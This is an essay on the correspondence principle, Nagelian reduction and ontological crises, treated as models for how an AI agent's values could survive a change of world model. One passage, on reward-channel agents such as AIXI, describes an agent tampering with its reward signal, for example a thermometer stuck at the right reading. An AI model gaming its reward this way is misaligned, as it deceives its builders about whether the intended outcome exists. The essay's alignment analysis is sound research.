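# The correspondence principle and intertheoretic reduction as models for preserving values across theories

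## Background: values stated in the terms of a theory that is later replaced

The correspondence principle and intertheoretic reduction are two accounts of how a new scientific theory relates to the one it replaces. According to the correspondence principle, the new theory must agree with the old one wherever the old one worked. According to the main philosophical account of reduction, one can derive the old theory from the new one, using statements that link their vocabularies. Both come from physics and its philosophy, where the aim is to preserve a body of successful predictions.

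Some writers on decision theory and ethics have proposed a similar requirement for values. People and other agents describe what they want in terms of some picture of the world, and that picture can change. If the new picture doesn't include what an agent wanted, the agent has to work out what to want now. Physics has a long record of carrying old successes over into new theories, so it is a natural place to look for a method.

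### Utility functions and what their numbers mean

A *world model*, often called an ontology, is the set of states, objects and laws that an agent uses to describe the world. A *utility function* assigns a number to each state or outcome in the model, with higher numbers for those the agent likes better. Agents seldom know which outcome an action will bring, so decision theorists use *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

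These numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with three holiday destinations. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. That ranking leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one can offer the traveller a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4. The formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the first scale into the second.

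Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is a *positive affine transformation*. It preserves every preference, including preferences between gambles. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.6 on the first scale, where Bangkok is worth 0.75, and 3.4 on the second, where Bangkok is worth 4. The traveller picks Bangkok on both scales. Squaring the first scale gives 0 for Amsterdam, 9/16 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. This keeps the ranking of the three cities, but the lottery, still worth 0.6, now beats Bangkok at about 0.56, so the squared scale represents a traveller more willing to take risks. Affine transformations also preserve the relative size of the gaps between utilities. On both original scales, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

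A utility of 4 means nothing by itself. If two physical theories each predict the period of an orbit, astronomers can compare the predictions directly once they agree on a unit of time. Two utility functions can only be compared by checking whether some positive affine transformation turns one into the other. Requiring a new utility function to "agree" with an old one can therefore only mean requiring that such a transformation exist.

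### When the world model changes

Values depend on a theory when a utility function takes its inputs from a world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the standard treatment of what happens when that theory is replaced. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In this model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature and therefore the utility. Then quantum physics replaces the classical model. In the new model, atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries, and the model may not include them at all. The old utility function is undefined for the new states, because nothing in the new description is the kind of input it takes. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

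*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world model of coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function requires a list of everyday objects with shapes and colours and throws an error when it receives something else. Dai thinks people are in a similar position without noticing. Their everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and treat pain as a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People get by because they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular calculations.

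The number of real cases is disputed. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the discussion forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives a believer who loses faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of self, other people and matter is much closer to the same world with gods added than either is to a world of particles. On this view, the hard cases are those in which the whole vocabulary changes. Losing one item from it is a milder problem, though the person who loses it may not find it mild.

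One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, which tries to maximize the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to bring about the changes. For example, the temperature agent is supposed to keep the region warm, and a thermometer stuck at the right reading would not accomplish that.

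De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model, O₁, into the terms of the old model, O₀, and then applying the old utility function U. A map φ assigns to every state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀, and the utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. The new utility function is therefore U∘φ. To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that makes the two models predict alike. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting the effect of an action with the old model, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly with the new model. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and states matched by the maps should produce similar sensor readings. A program adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability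 distribution approximates another, and adjusts both maps to make the total small.

The paper's only test is a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The program ran ten times from random starting points. Its best map matched each end, and the square next to it, with its counterpart in the old corridor, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares (0.503 to 0.496). Composing this map with the old utility function gives 1 for the right end and 0 for every other square, which is the answer de Blanc had thought intuitive beforehand.

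The program fits the map using only how states follow one another and what the sensors report, and the utility function enters after the map is complete. An agent that wanted the second square from the left would therefore get the same φ, and its new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. Perhaps it should care half as much about the middle square, but a good match of predictions is no reason to think so. If two old states behaved alike and looked alike to the sensors, swapping them in the map would not worsen the fit, even if the agent valued one and was indifferent to the other. In the corridor example, intuition rather than the fit confirmed the result. De Blanc even allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might want to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor had turned out longer than expected.

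De Blanc presents the method as a first step, because it is ad hoc, works only for models with finitely many states, and becomes impractical when the models are large. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The old and new models can be compared only because of this assumption, since both make predictions about the same sensor readings.

### Two models from the philosophy of science

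Physicists and philosophers have long studied how old and new theories compare, and they have used the word "reduction" for two different relations. The philosopher Thomas Nickles drew the distinction, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*.

The relation familiar to physicists is agreement in a limit, where the new theory's results approach those of the old theory as some quantity becomes very small or very large. In an example from Batterman's *Theories between theories* (1995), special relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics as (v/c)², the squared ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light, goes to zero. The correspondence principle gets its name from Niels Bohr's work on the atom. Philosophers now also speak of a *generalized correspondence principle*, a demand on new theories in general, which is broader than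 anything Bohr meant by the phrase, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* explains.

Philosophers have more often used "reduction" to mean derivation. In the account Ernest Nagel developed from the 1940s onward, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. Where the old theory uses terms that the new one lacks, *bridge laws* connect those terms to the new theory's. A bridge law might, for example, connect temperature with the mean kinetic energy of molecules. The current version of the encyclopedia's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* adds that for Nagel, a bridge law in any non-trivial reduction is a scientific hypothesis, which evidence can support or undermine.

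If the two theories agree in a limit, the temperature agent could keep its old preferences in situations where classical physics is accurate enough. With bridge laws, it could identify which quantum states count as the region being warm and continue to prefer those. De Blanc's φ resembles a set of bridge laws that a program has found by matching predictions.

### "It all adds up to normality"

A popular saying expresses the same expectation more loosely. "It all adds up to normality" comes from Greg Egan's 1992 science fiction novel *Quarantine*, which is based on what Egan calls a "tongue-in-cheek" answer to the dispute over what quantum mechanics implies about reality. The saying became known on LessWrong as Egan's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it there in *Living in Many Worlds*, a post of 5 June 2008, to discourage readers from building strange philosophies on the many-worlds interpretation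 of quantum mechanics, in which all possible outcomes of a measurement occur. However strange the theory is, it is supposed to explain the familiar world. An older version of LessWrong's *Egan's law* gives the example that apples did not stop falling when general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

The saying leaves unclear what counts as "normality". *Adding up to normality*, a critical post by a forum member called Esar, tests a strict reading: for every true sentence of ordinary language, a true theory must contain a true counterpart. A stick in a glass of water is a problem for this reading, because someone may sincerely report having seen it bend. Most of those who replied retreated to a weaker reading, on which a theory must account for the stick's having *looked* bent but may deny that it bent. Esar answered that the saying then protects only appearances, such as the sky's looking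 blue, and cannot show that something we cherish, such as free will, must survive the next theory.

The weaker reading is enough for physics, since a theory that contradicts past observations has already failed. But it is a poor basis for values, because most values do not concern appearances. For example, the temperature agent wants the region to be warm and the robot wants the coins, regardless of what they observe.

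The saying has nonetheless been extended from predictions to values. LessWrong's *Egan's law* includes a "weaker extension" to ethics, which holds that moral theorizing should generally end up explaining why one should not eat babies. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky went further and argued that learning what a valued thing consists of should by default leave its value unchanged, so that the new theory adds up to "moral normality". Yudkowsky offers this as a norm, not a description of how minds work. Dai doubts that people can count on it, because evolution put human world models together piecemeal and there may be no principled way to translate the values attached to them.

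### What a requirement on values has to settle

A *correspondence requirement on values* would require a new utility function to agree with the old one wherever the old world model worked. This requirement is not obviously coherent. The two functions take different inputs, their outputs have no common zero or unit, and "worked" refers only to the model's predictions. Classical physics worked for the temperature agent in that it correctly predicted the thermometer readings, but we would need a further argument to conclude that the agent's classical preferences were also sound.

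Even if the requirement makes sense, it may not select exactly one successor. Dai raised the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. A reader replied that the problem is instead having too many, because a great many translations are acceptable if the robot only has to keep collecting change in the surroundings it was built for. Both could be right about different cases, and an agent needs to know which kind of case it faces before it acts.

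A physicist who ignores the old theory's successes will eventually be contradicted by the observations behind them, because the old and new theories must account for the same evidence. This shared evidence is the *empirical anchor* of the comparison, and in de Blanc's corridor the sensor readings supply it. But an agent that changes its world model can drop an old value without making any wrong predictions. If dropping the value is still a mistake, it must be a mistake by some standard other than observation.

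## What the correspondence principle asks of a new physical theory

Niels Bohr introduced the name "correspondence principle" in 1920 for a relation within atomic theory. Most physicists now use it instead to mean that quantum mechanics must give the same results as classical mechanics wherever classical mechanics worked. In 1971, the philosopher Heinz Post extended this idea to scientific theories in general, and his version is the one that resembles a requirement on values.

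### Bohr's principle and the textbook version

Bohr's model of the atom allows the electron only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on from the lowest energy upward. The electron emits light only when it jumps to a lower orbit, and that light has a single frequency, equal to the difference in energy divided by Planck's constant, h. In classical physics, an orbiting electron radiates all the time. If it goes round ω times a second, its motion is a sum of simple oscillations, or *harmonics*, with frequencies ω, 2ω, 3ω and so on, and it emits light at all of these frequencies together.

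Bohr noticed that a jump of one step corresponds to the first harmonic and a jump of two steps to the second, and that for high orbits the frequencies in the two accounts almost coincide. In hydrogen, a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99 produces light with a frequency about 1.5% above the first harmonic of orbit 100. For a jump from orbit 3 to orbit 2, the frequency is 87.5% above the first harmonic of orbit 3.

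Scholars disagree about which part of this Bohr meant by the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bohr describes three readings. Some take the principle to be the agreement of frequencies at large n. Others take it to be a similar agreement about brightness, with the probability of a jump depending on the strength of the matching harmonic. Bokulich (2009), in *Three Puzzles about Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, reads it as a *selection rule* under which an electron can make a jump of a given size if, and only if, its classical orbit contains the harmonic of that number. If an orbit has only a first and a third harmonic, an electron in orbit 100 can jump to orbit 99 or 97 but not to 98.

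A 1922 lecture by Bohr supports reading the correspondence principle as a selection rule. Hydrogen's red line is produced by the jump from orbit 3 to orbit 2, and its green line by the jump from 4 to 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bohr called the green line the octave of the red one and named this relationship the "correspondence principle". He admitted that the green line's frequency is not double the red line's (it is about 1.35 times as high). At such low orbits the classical and quantum frequencies do not agree even roughly, so Bohr can hardly have meant the principle to be about their agreement in the limit of large orbits. He also insisted that the principle was a law of quantum theory itself. Arnold Sommerfeld, another founder of the theory, was less impressed and called it a "magic wand" for bringing classical results into quantum theory.

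The textbook version of the principle had appeared by 1933, when Max Born's *Atomic Physics* presented it as a demand that the new mechanics give the same results as the old for large masses and large orbits. When Bohr's collaborator Léon Rosenfeld suggested something similar, Bohr protested that this was not a principle, only "an obvious requirement for the theory".

The correspondence principle is easy to state wrongly. Many textbooks say that quantum mechanics turns into classical mechanics as the quantum number n goes to infinity, but Liboff (1984), in *The correspondence principle revisited*, gives two simple systems for which this fails, a particle in a box and a rigid rotating body. For a particle of mass m that bounces between two walls a distance L apart, the frequency of the light from a jump between adjacent energy levels differs from the classical frequency by h/8mL², however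 large n is. As n grows, this difference shrinks as a fraction of the frequency, but the difference itself goes to zero only if h does. Anyone who requires two theories to agree in a limit therefore has to specify which limit and what counts as agreement.

### Post's general principle

Post called the older theory S and the newer one L. He held that any acceptable L should account for the success of S by "degenerating" into S under the conditions in which tests have confirmed S well. He expected this to hold even across scientific revolutions. He meant it both as a description of the last 300 years of science and as a rule for scientists, with theories that broke it belonging in the "wastepaper basket".

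One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table. Quantum mechanics changed how chemists understand the atom, but not the order of the elements. Post inferred that well-tested, low-level patterns last, while the higher, less-tested levels of a theory are open to change.

Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, a review of a book of essays on Post's article, writes the principle as a formula:

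S* = T(L|Q)

Here S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory. L|Q is the new theory restricted by a condition Q, and T translates the result into the old theory's terms. The formula requires the new theory, once restricted and translated, to match S*, perhaps only approximately.

Experimenters identify S*, the successful part of S, only provisionally, because the extent of a theory's success is always a conjecture. Post conceded that this part may turn out to be smaller when judged by L than it had seemed when judged by S. Hartmann uses this concession against two of the book's contributors, Newton da Costa and Steven French, who hold that a theory that works in some domain will keep working there "for all time". If later theories can change the boundaries of that domain, it is unclear what exactly will keep working.

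Theorists supply the new theory, L, and they usually have to get Q, the condition under which the old theory still works, from L. For relativity, Q requires that bodies move slowly compared with light. Newton's mechanics contains no special speed, so a physicist who knew only that theory could not have said at what speed it would begin to fail.

T is the hardest part to pin down. Hartmann notes that it may be more complicated than matching terms one to one, and sometimes a single term has two possible counterparts. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, discusses an example that the philosopher Hartry Field raised in 1973. Relativity has a rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and a total relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Field asked which of them Newton was talking about, and thought there was no very good answer. The two masses are practically equal at low speeds,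 so the experiments that confirmed Newton's theory could not distinguish between them, and a physicist can choose either and recover the old results.

De Blanc's map φ plays the same role as T, since it translates states of the new model into states of the old. Post's principle also requires something like de Blanc's shared sensors, because S and L must refer to at least some facts that are identifiably the same, such as the position of a planet on a given night.

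### Special relativity with numbers

In special relativity, a body of rest mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Newton's formula is ½mv². They look unrelated until one expands the relativistic formula in powers of v/c:

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + smaller terms)

At 300 km/s, faster than any spacecraft so far, v/c is 0.001. The factor γ exceeds 1 by about 5 parts in 10 million, and Newton's kinetic energy is too low by less than one part in a million. At 0.6 of the speed of light, γ is 1.25 and the kinetic energy is 0.25mc². Newton's formula gives 0.18mc², which is 28% too low. The first correction in the expansion raises Newton's figure to about 0.229mc², and the next raises it to about 0.243mc².

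The expansion sets no speed at which Newton's theory stops working. If physicists can measure kinetic energy to within 1%, they will detect no error in Newton's formula up to about 35,000 km/s. If they can measure it to one part in a million, they will detect an error at about 350 km/s. The domain of success therefore depends on the accuracy of the measurements as well as on the two theories, and Q means "slow enough for this accuracy".

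Post required the new theory, L, to account for the success of the old theory, S, and not just match its results. The expansion of the relativistic formula does this by showing that Newton's formula is its first term and that the remaining terms were too small for anyone to notice. A list of the same relativistic predictions without the formula would match Newton's results equally well but wouldn't explain why his formula worked.

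### Seven ways for theories to correspond

Few pairs of theories fit together this neatly. Hartmann draws on the essays on Post's article to list seven relations that can hold between an old theory and a new one, and regards the list as probably incomplete.

| Correspondence of | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Some of the old vocabulary | "Mass" in Newton's mechanics and in relativity |
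| Numbers | The values of some quantities | The spectrum of hydrogen in Bohr's model and in quantum mechanics |
| Observations | What an observer should expect to see under stated conditions | A ball bouncing between two walls, in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics |
| Initial or boundary conditions | A consequence of the old theory, as a starting assumption of the new one | Successive theories of the origin of life |
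| Laws | Some of the old laws, usually as approximations | Kinetic energy at low speeds |
| Models | A model that the old theory used | The harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, in classical and quantum physics |
| Structure | Mathematical structure | The rules for changing between moving observers in Newton's mechanics and in relativity |

Correspondence of terms is the minimal kind. Hartmann thinks the other kinds presuppose it, but it guarantees little, because a term can stay in use while its meaning changes. Numerical agreement is also weak. Bohr's model and modern quantum mechanics give nearly the same hydrogen spectrum from very different assumptions, so matching numbers are no evidence that two theories describe the same kind of atom. Numerical agreement is also a poor guide to finding a new theory, because scientists can check it only once they have the theory.

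Observational correspondence has the same drawback, and it falls short of what Post wanted. According to the philosopher Arthur Fine, Bohm's theory reproduces the observations that classical physics predicts for a ball bouncing between two walls, but not the classical account of what the ball is doing. Matching the observations is enough for someone who cares only about them, but not for the temperature agent.

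Correspondence of initial conditions is looser still, since the new theory takes over an assumption from the old one without explaining it. Hartmann suspects that Post meant correspondence of laws, the relation in the kinetic energy example, which also brings numerical agreement. Correspondence of models or structures is more useful to scientists looking for a new theory, but it doesn't guarantee that the new theory will explain the old one's success. Two theories can share much of their mathematical structure and still make different predictions, because the structure is often only distantly related to what experimenters measure.

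All seven relations concern what Hartmann calls epistemological correspondence. Hartmann also defines *ontological* correspondence, which holds when some or all of the things in the old theory also exist in the new one, but sets it aside because it raises difficult problems about what scientific terms refer to. Someone studying predictions can do without it, but an ontological crisis occurs exactly when ontological correspondence fails. A new theory can stand in several of the seven relations to its predecessor even if the thing an agent valued doesn't exist in the new theory.

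### Rest energy

Hans Radder, a philosopher of science, pointed out that some equations of a new theory survive the limit without turning into anything in the old theory. The total energy of a body in relativity is γmc², which expands to

E = mc² + ½mv² + smaller terms

As v/c goes to zero, the smaller terms become negligible beside ½mv², which is Newton's kinetic energy. The first term, the *rest energy*, doesn't contain v, so it doesn't change. Newton's mechanics has no such quantity, even though at 300 km/s the rest energy is two million times the kinetic energy.

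The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relations between physical theories lists mc² as the classical counterpart of the relativistic energy. This seems wrong if it means that Newtonian physicists had such a formula, but the term does no harm in the low-speed limit. In *Ideas and Methods*, from the Einstein Papers, Einstein observed that the equation of motion fixes a body's energy only up to a constant. Classical energies, like utilities, have an arbitrary zero. As long as the rest mass stays the same, subtracting mc² from every energy changes no prediction about motion. Einstein was still inclined to give the term a physical meaning, because its form connects it so closely with the terms that follow it in the expansion of the energy. The term matters a great deal in nuclear reactions, where rest mass changes.

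Radder's example counts against the equality in S* = T(L|Q). Even under the condition Q, relativity contains something that the old theory lacked, so the translation must discard part of it. The example is still compatible with a weaker condition, which requires only that the restricted new theory *include* the successes of the old one. This is all a physicist needs to keep Newton's predictions, and it allows the new theory to add content within the old domain.

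### Quantum mechanics as the exception

The only clear counterexample Post found to the general principle was the relation between quantum mechanics and classical mechanics, the case that had given the principle its name. Post denied that quantum mechanics strictly reduces to classical mechanics, although some textbooks suggest it does. Post still kept the principle. He thought quantum mechanics was incomplete, and he took its failure to recover classical physics as a reason not to accept it as the successor to classical mechanics.

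Hartmann sets out the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true: Post's principle correctly describes the history of science, we are justified in believing quantum mechanics, and quantum and classical mechanics share a common set of phenomena. Post gave up the second. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts the third, arguing that some phenomena have quantum models and others classical ones, with no overlap. If that is right, the principle doesn't apply to this pair of theories. Hartmann believes that most physicists think quantum mechanics covers classical phenomena in principle and only the difficulty of the calculations prevents its use there. Radder also keeps the principle, but holds that the two theories correspond in a more complicated way than Post required.

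Post's solution requires physicists to reject quantum mechanics, but that is their best-tested theory, so there is more reason to doubt the rule than the theory. His solution also weakens the historical claim, because if every failure of correspondence counts against the new theory, the record of successful theories will support the principle whatever happens.

### Which theory is the predecessor?

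To apply the principle, scientists also have to know which older theory a new one must recover. Hartmann gives high-temperature superconductivity as a case where they didn't. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. The standard explanation for conventional ones is the Bardeen-Cooper-Schrieffer (BCS) theory, in which vibrations in the crystal help electrons form pairs. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity at unusually high temperatures in copper oxides, which the BCS theory does not explain. For example, the theory predicts that the temperature at which superconductivity sets in keeps rising as more electron states become available. *Cooper Pairing Mediated by Onsite Exchange* (2026) points out that in the newer materials this temperature peaks and then falls as the number of charge carriers changes.

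When Hartmann wrote, some theorists wanted to stay as close as possible to the BCS theory, hoping to treat all superconductors together. Others proposed models that do not turn into the BCS theory in any limit. Under Post's rule, the second group should discard their models if the BCS theory is the predecessor, but the rule does not apply to those models if the copper oxides are a separate domain. Physicists could find out which was the case only by doing the research that the rule was supposed to guide.

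The dispute has lasted, and *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) describes three schools that differ in how much of the BCS theory they keep. One keeps the idea of a "glue" between electrons but replaces the crystal's vibrations with magnetic fluctuations. Another derives the pairing from purely repulsive forces but still uses a BCS-type equation. The third, which follows Philip Anderson, attributes the pairing to a magnetic interaction between neighbouring sites and needs no glue. In October 2026, *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (Engineers Online) reported that researchers had identified the mechanism in one family of materials. That brings an explanation for the other families closer, but it doesn't yet establish that one theory should cover them all.

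The choice can be just as puzzling when a new theory does reduce to an old one. Another essay that Hartmann reviews concerns the "Fifth Force", which physicists once proposed to explain a violation of symmetry in certain quantum systems. In a suitable limit, the theory reduces to Newton's law of gravitation. It is not obvious why a theory of those systems should have had to preserve a law about the Sun and the Earth. The physicists had detailed reasons for connecting the two, but those reasons came from the physics of the case and could not have come from Post's principle.

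In *Modeling High-Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), Hartmann concludes that a correspondence principle is at best one of the tools that might guide scientists. De Blanc's agents do not have to choose a predecessor because each starts with exactly one old model.

### The case for strong continuity

Saunders accepts that an old theory will always contain some theorem or explanation that has no exact counterpart in the new one. But Saunders thinks most of the losses philosophers cite are insignificant, because they concern interpretations of a theory, while its mathematical structure survives and develops.

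For example, a mathematical technique from ancient astronomy has survived both the Copernican and the quantum revolutions, although scientists have abandoned the model of the heavens it was invented for. Greek astronomers described the path of a planet with *epicycles*, circles whose centres move along other circles. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre and kept the epicycles. Adding up circular motions in this way is an early form of Fourier analysis, which physicists still use and which Bohr used to divide the electron's orbit into harmonics.

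Saunders's stronger example is relativity. Suppose one observer moves past another at speed v. In Newton's mechanics, the moving observer converts a position x at time t into x − vt. In relativity, the result is γ(x − vt), and the observer must also convert times. Small changes to Einstein's own reasoning yield both sets of rules as a single family with one adjustable number, a speed that is the same for every observer. The rules are Newton's if this speed is infinite and Einstein's if it is finite. Both theories also connect conservation to symmetry. Energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved because they are the same in all places.

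This is better evidence of continuity than a match in the predictions, since it shows exactly where the two theories agree and where they differ. But Saunders warns that it doesn't establish how closely their predictions agree in practice. That depends on how fast the solutions of the equations approach each other as v/c shrinks, and for which forces, which physicists have to prove case by case.

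Hartmann accepts that mathematical structures often carry over from one theory to the next, but finds Saunders's wider defence somewhat too easy, because Saunders counts the parts that survive as significant and dismisses much of the rest, including what the theory says exists and even some of its laws. The complaint is fair about the history of science, and it is more serious for values, because people usually care about the things a theory says exist.

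Saunders also limits the claim to *dynamics*, meaning theories of motion and fields that have a consistent mathematical form and many confirmed quantitative applications. Saunders argues that only mathematics can make a "pattern" shared by two theories more than a metaphor, and the argument is unlikely to carry over to any other empirical science. A utility function is at least a mathematical object, but most people's values have never had such an exact form or a record of confirmed applications.

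A theory's structure can survive even when something it was thought to describe turns out not to exist. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. Relativity eliminated the ether, but Maxwell's equations for light remained in use. Saunders calls this the most significant case in dynamics of a term that turned out to refer to nothing, but doesn't count it as the loss of a successful theory, since no mechanical model of the ether had ever properly explained light. An agent that wanted the ether to stay at rest could also have kept using Maxwell's equations, but its goal would have been about something that doesn't exist.

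## How one theory is derived from another through bridge laws

In Hartmann's formula for Post's principle, a translation T puts the new theory's results into the old theory's terms, but the formula doesn't show where T comes from. Bridge laws are one way to supply it. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel set out in detail how they work in a reduction, which he saw as explaining one theory by another.

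### Derivability and connectability

Nagel's first condition, *derivability*, requires that the laws of the old theory follow logically from the assumptions of the new one. When both theories use the same terms, the deduction needs no bridge laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics, for example, both deal with distances, times and accelerations. Nagel called these reductions *homogeneous* and thought them too straightforward to need much discussion.

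Thermodynamics, the science of heat, is a harder case. Its laws contain the terms "temperature" and "entropy", which don't occur in the principles of mechanics. The conclusion of a valid argument normally can't contain a term that its premises lack, so we can't derive a law about temperature from mechanics alone. Nagel's second condition, *connectability*, therefore requires a bridge law for each missing term.

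Logic does allow some exceptions. "Gases consist of molecules" implies "either gases consist of molecules or the gas law is true", even though the premise doesn't mention the gas law. Nagel answered that any statement could come after the "or", including the denial of the gas law. If this trick could establish the law, it could also establish its denial, which is impossible unless the theory of molecules contradicts itself.

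A derivation can fail even when every missing term has a bridge law. Suppose we know only that a gas has a certain temperature whenever its molecules have a certain energy. The gas might also have that temperature for some other reason, so we can't replace "temperature" with "energy" in the old laws. An "if and only if" link would allow the replacement, but the rewritten laws would still have to follow from the new theory.

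### The gas law

Nagel's main example is the gas law, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero, and k Boltzmann's constant. (Thermodynamics itself does not refer to molecules, so there a single constant for the given amount of gas replaces Nk.) The new theory is the kinetic theory, in which a gas is a large number of tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws. The derivation below follows Tešić's *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*.

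It begins with pure mechanics. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed vₓ and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. In a box of length L, it returns after a time of 2L/vₓ, so it exerts an average force of mvₓ²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall and adding up all the molecules gives

p = (Nm/V)⟨vₓ²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. The next step needs an auxiliary assumption, that the molecules do not favour any direction. The average of vₓ² is then a third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. Since a molecule's kinetic energy E is ½mv², it follows that

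pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

Everything so far follows from the kinetic theory and its auxiliary assumptions, without mentioning temperature. In a litre of helium at atmospheric pressure, for example, pV is about 101 joules, so the atoms have a total kinetic energy of about 152 joules, whether the gas is hot or cold.

The bridge law comes next:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

At 300 K (about 27°C), this makes the mean kinetic energy of a molecule about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Substituting (3/2)kT for ⟨E⟩ in the previous equation gives pV = NkT, and this step is again a deduction.

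Tešić also uses an argument from Richard Feynman's lectures to explain why physicists believe the bridge law. Two gases on either side of a frictionless piston push it back and forth until their pressures are equal. The piston still jiggles after that, because molecules hit it irregularly, and the jiggling passes energy from one gas to the other until the mean kinetic energy is the same on both sides. In thermodynamics, two bodies have the same temperature once they have been in contact long enough to stop changing. The gases therefore reach the same mean kinetic energy under the same conditions in which they reach the same temperature. This shows that one quantity depends on the other, and our choice of temperature scale makes them proportional.

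### Identity, law or convention?

Nagel considered whether a bridge law is a statement about the meanings of words, a convention, or a statement of fact. He rejected the first option for the law linking temperature to molecular energy. People who say their milk is at 10°C usually know nothing about its molecules, so they can hardly be talking about molecular energy.

It was harder to decide whether the bridge law was a convention or a factual claim. Experimenters could not directly measure the mean energy of the molecules in a gas, so the law might be merely a decision to count temperature as a measure of that energy. But they could calculate the energy from other experiments, such as measurements of the gas's viscosity or of heat flow through it, and then check whether it was proportional to the temperature. Nagel concluded that the law's status depends on how the theory is set up. The law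 is a convention if the theory connects to experiment only through temperature, but a hypothesis that could turn out to be false if the theory also connects to experiment in other ways.

Pressure and volume do not provide an independent test of the bridge law. The mean energy can be calculated from them using pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩, but comparing it with the temperature only tests the gas law again. Nagel thought that if the gas law were the only law to follow from the kinetic theory, the bridge law would be an ad hoc assumption and the theory "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered".

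Deducing a theory is easy if any premises are allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that every theory follows from itself and from any self-contradictory theory. Nagel therefore also required the new theory to have evidence of its own and to improve on the old laws. The kinetic theory does both. The derivation above ignores the size of the molecules and any attraction between them. Accounting for these gives van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better. The theory also connects the constant in the gas law to Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of gas. Physicists can calculate that number from experiments on heat, crystals and the random motion of particles suspended in a liquid, and the results agree well.

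Some of Nagel's critics thought bridge laws were unnecessary because scientists now *define* temperature as mean kinetic energy. Nagel replied that this definition lets one derive a sentence that looks like the gas law, but not the law that earlier experimenters had confirmed. To derive that law, one must add that what they called temperature is the newly defined quantity, which is the bridge law again. An agent that redefined "warm" in terms of its new world model would need the same kind of premise before it could claim that its goal had stayed the same.

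Philosophers still disagree about how strong the link must be. By 1970 Nagel accepted both identities and lawlike connections. Some of his successors insist on identity. Physicists discovered, for example, that light waves are electromagnetic waves, not a separate kind of wave. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend a version of Nagel's approach that requires only a correlation. As Tešić explains, a correlation lets us derive the old law but does not show that the two things are identical. Either kind of link is enough for making predictions, but an agent might reasonably value something and be indifferent to whatever merely accompanies it.

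### Galileo's law and the corrected theory

Galileo's law, supposedly an easy case, cannot strictly be derived from Newton's theory. Galileo held that a body falling near the ground has a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, so the acceleration at a height h is smaller than at the ground by a fraction of about 2h/R, where R is the Earth's radius. At 100 metres the difference is about 0.003%. A stone dropped from that height in a vacuum takes about 4.5 seconds to land, and the two theories' predictions differ by roughly 60 millionths of a second.

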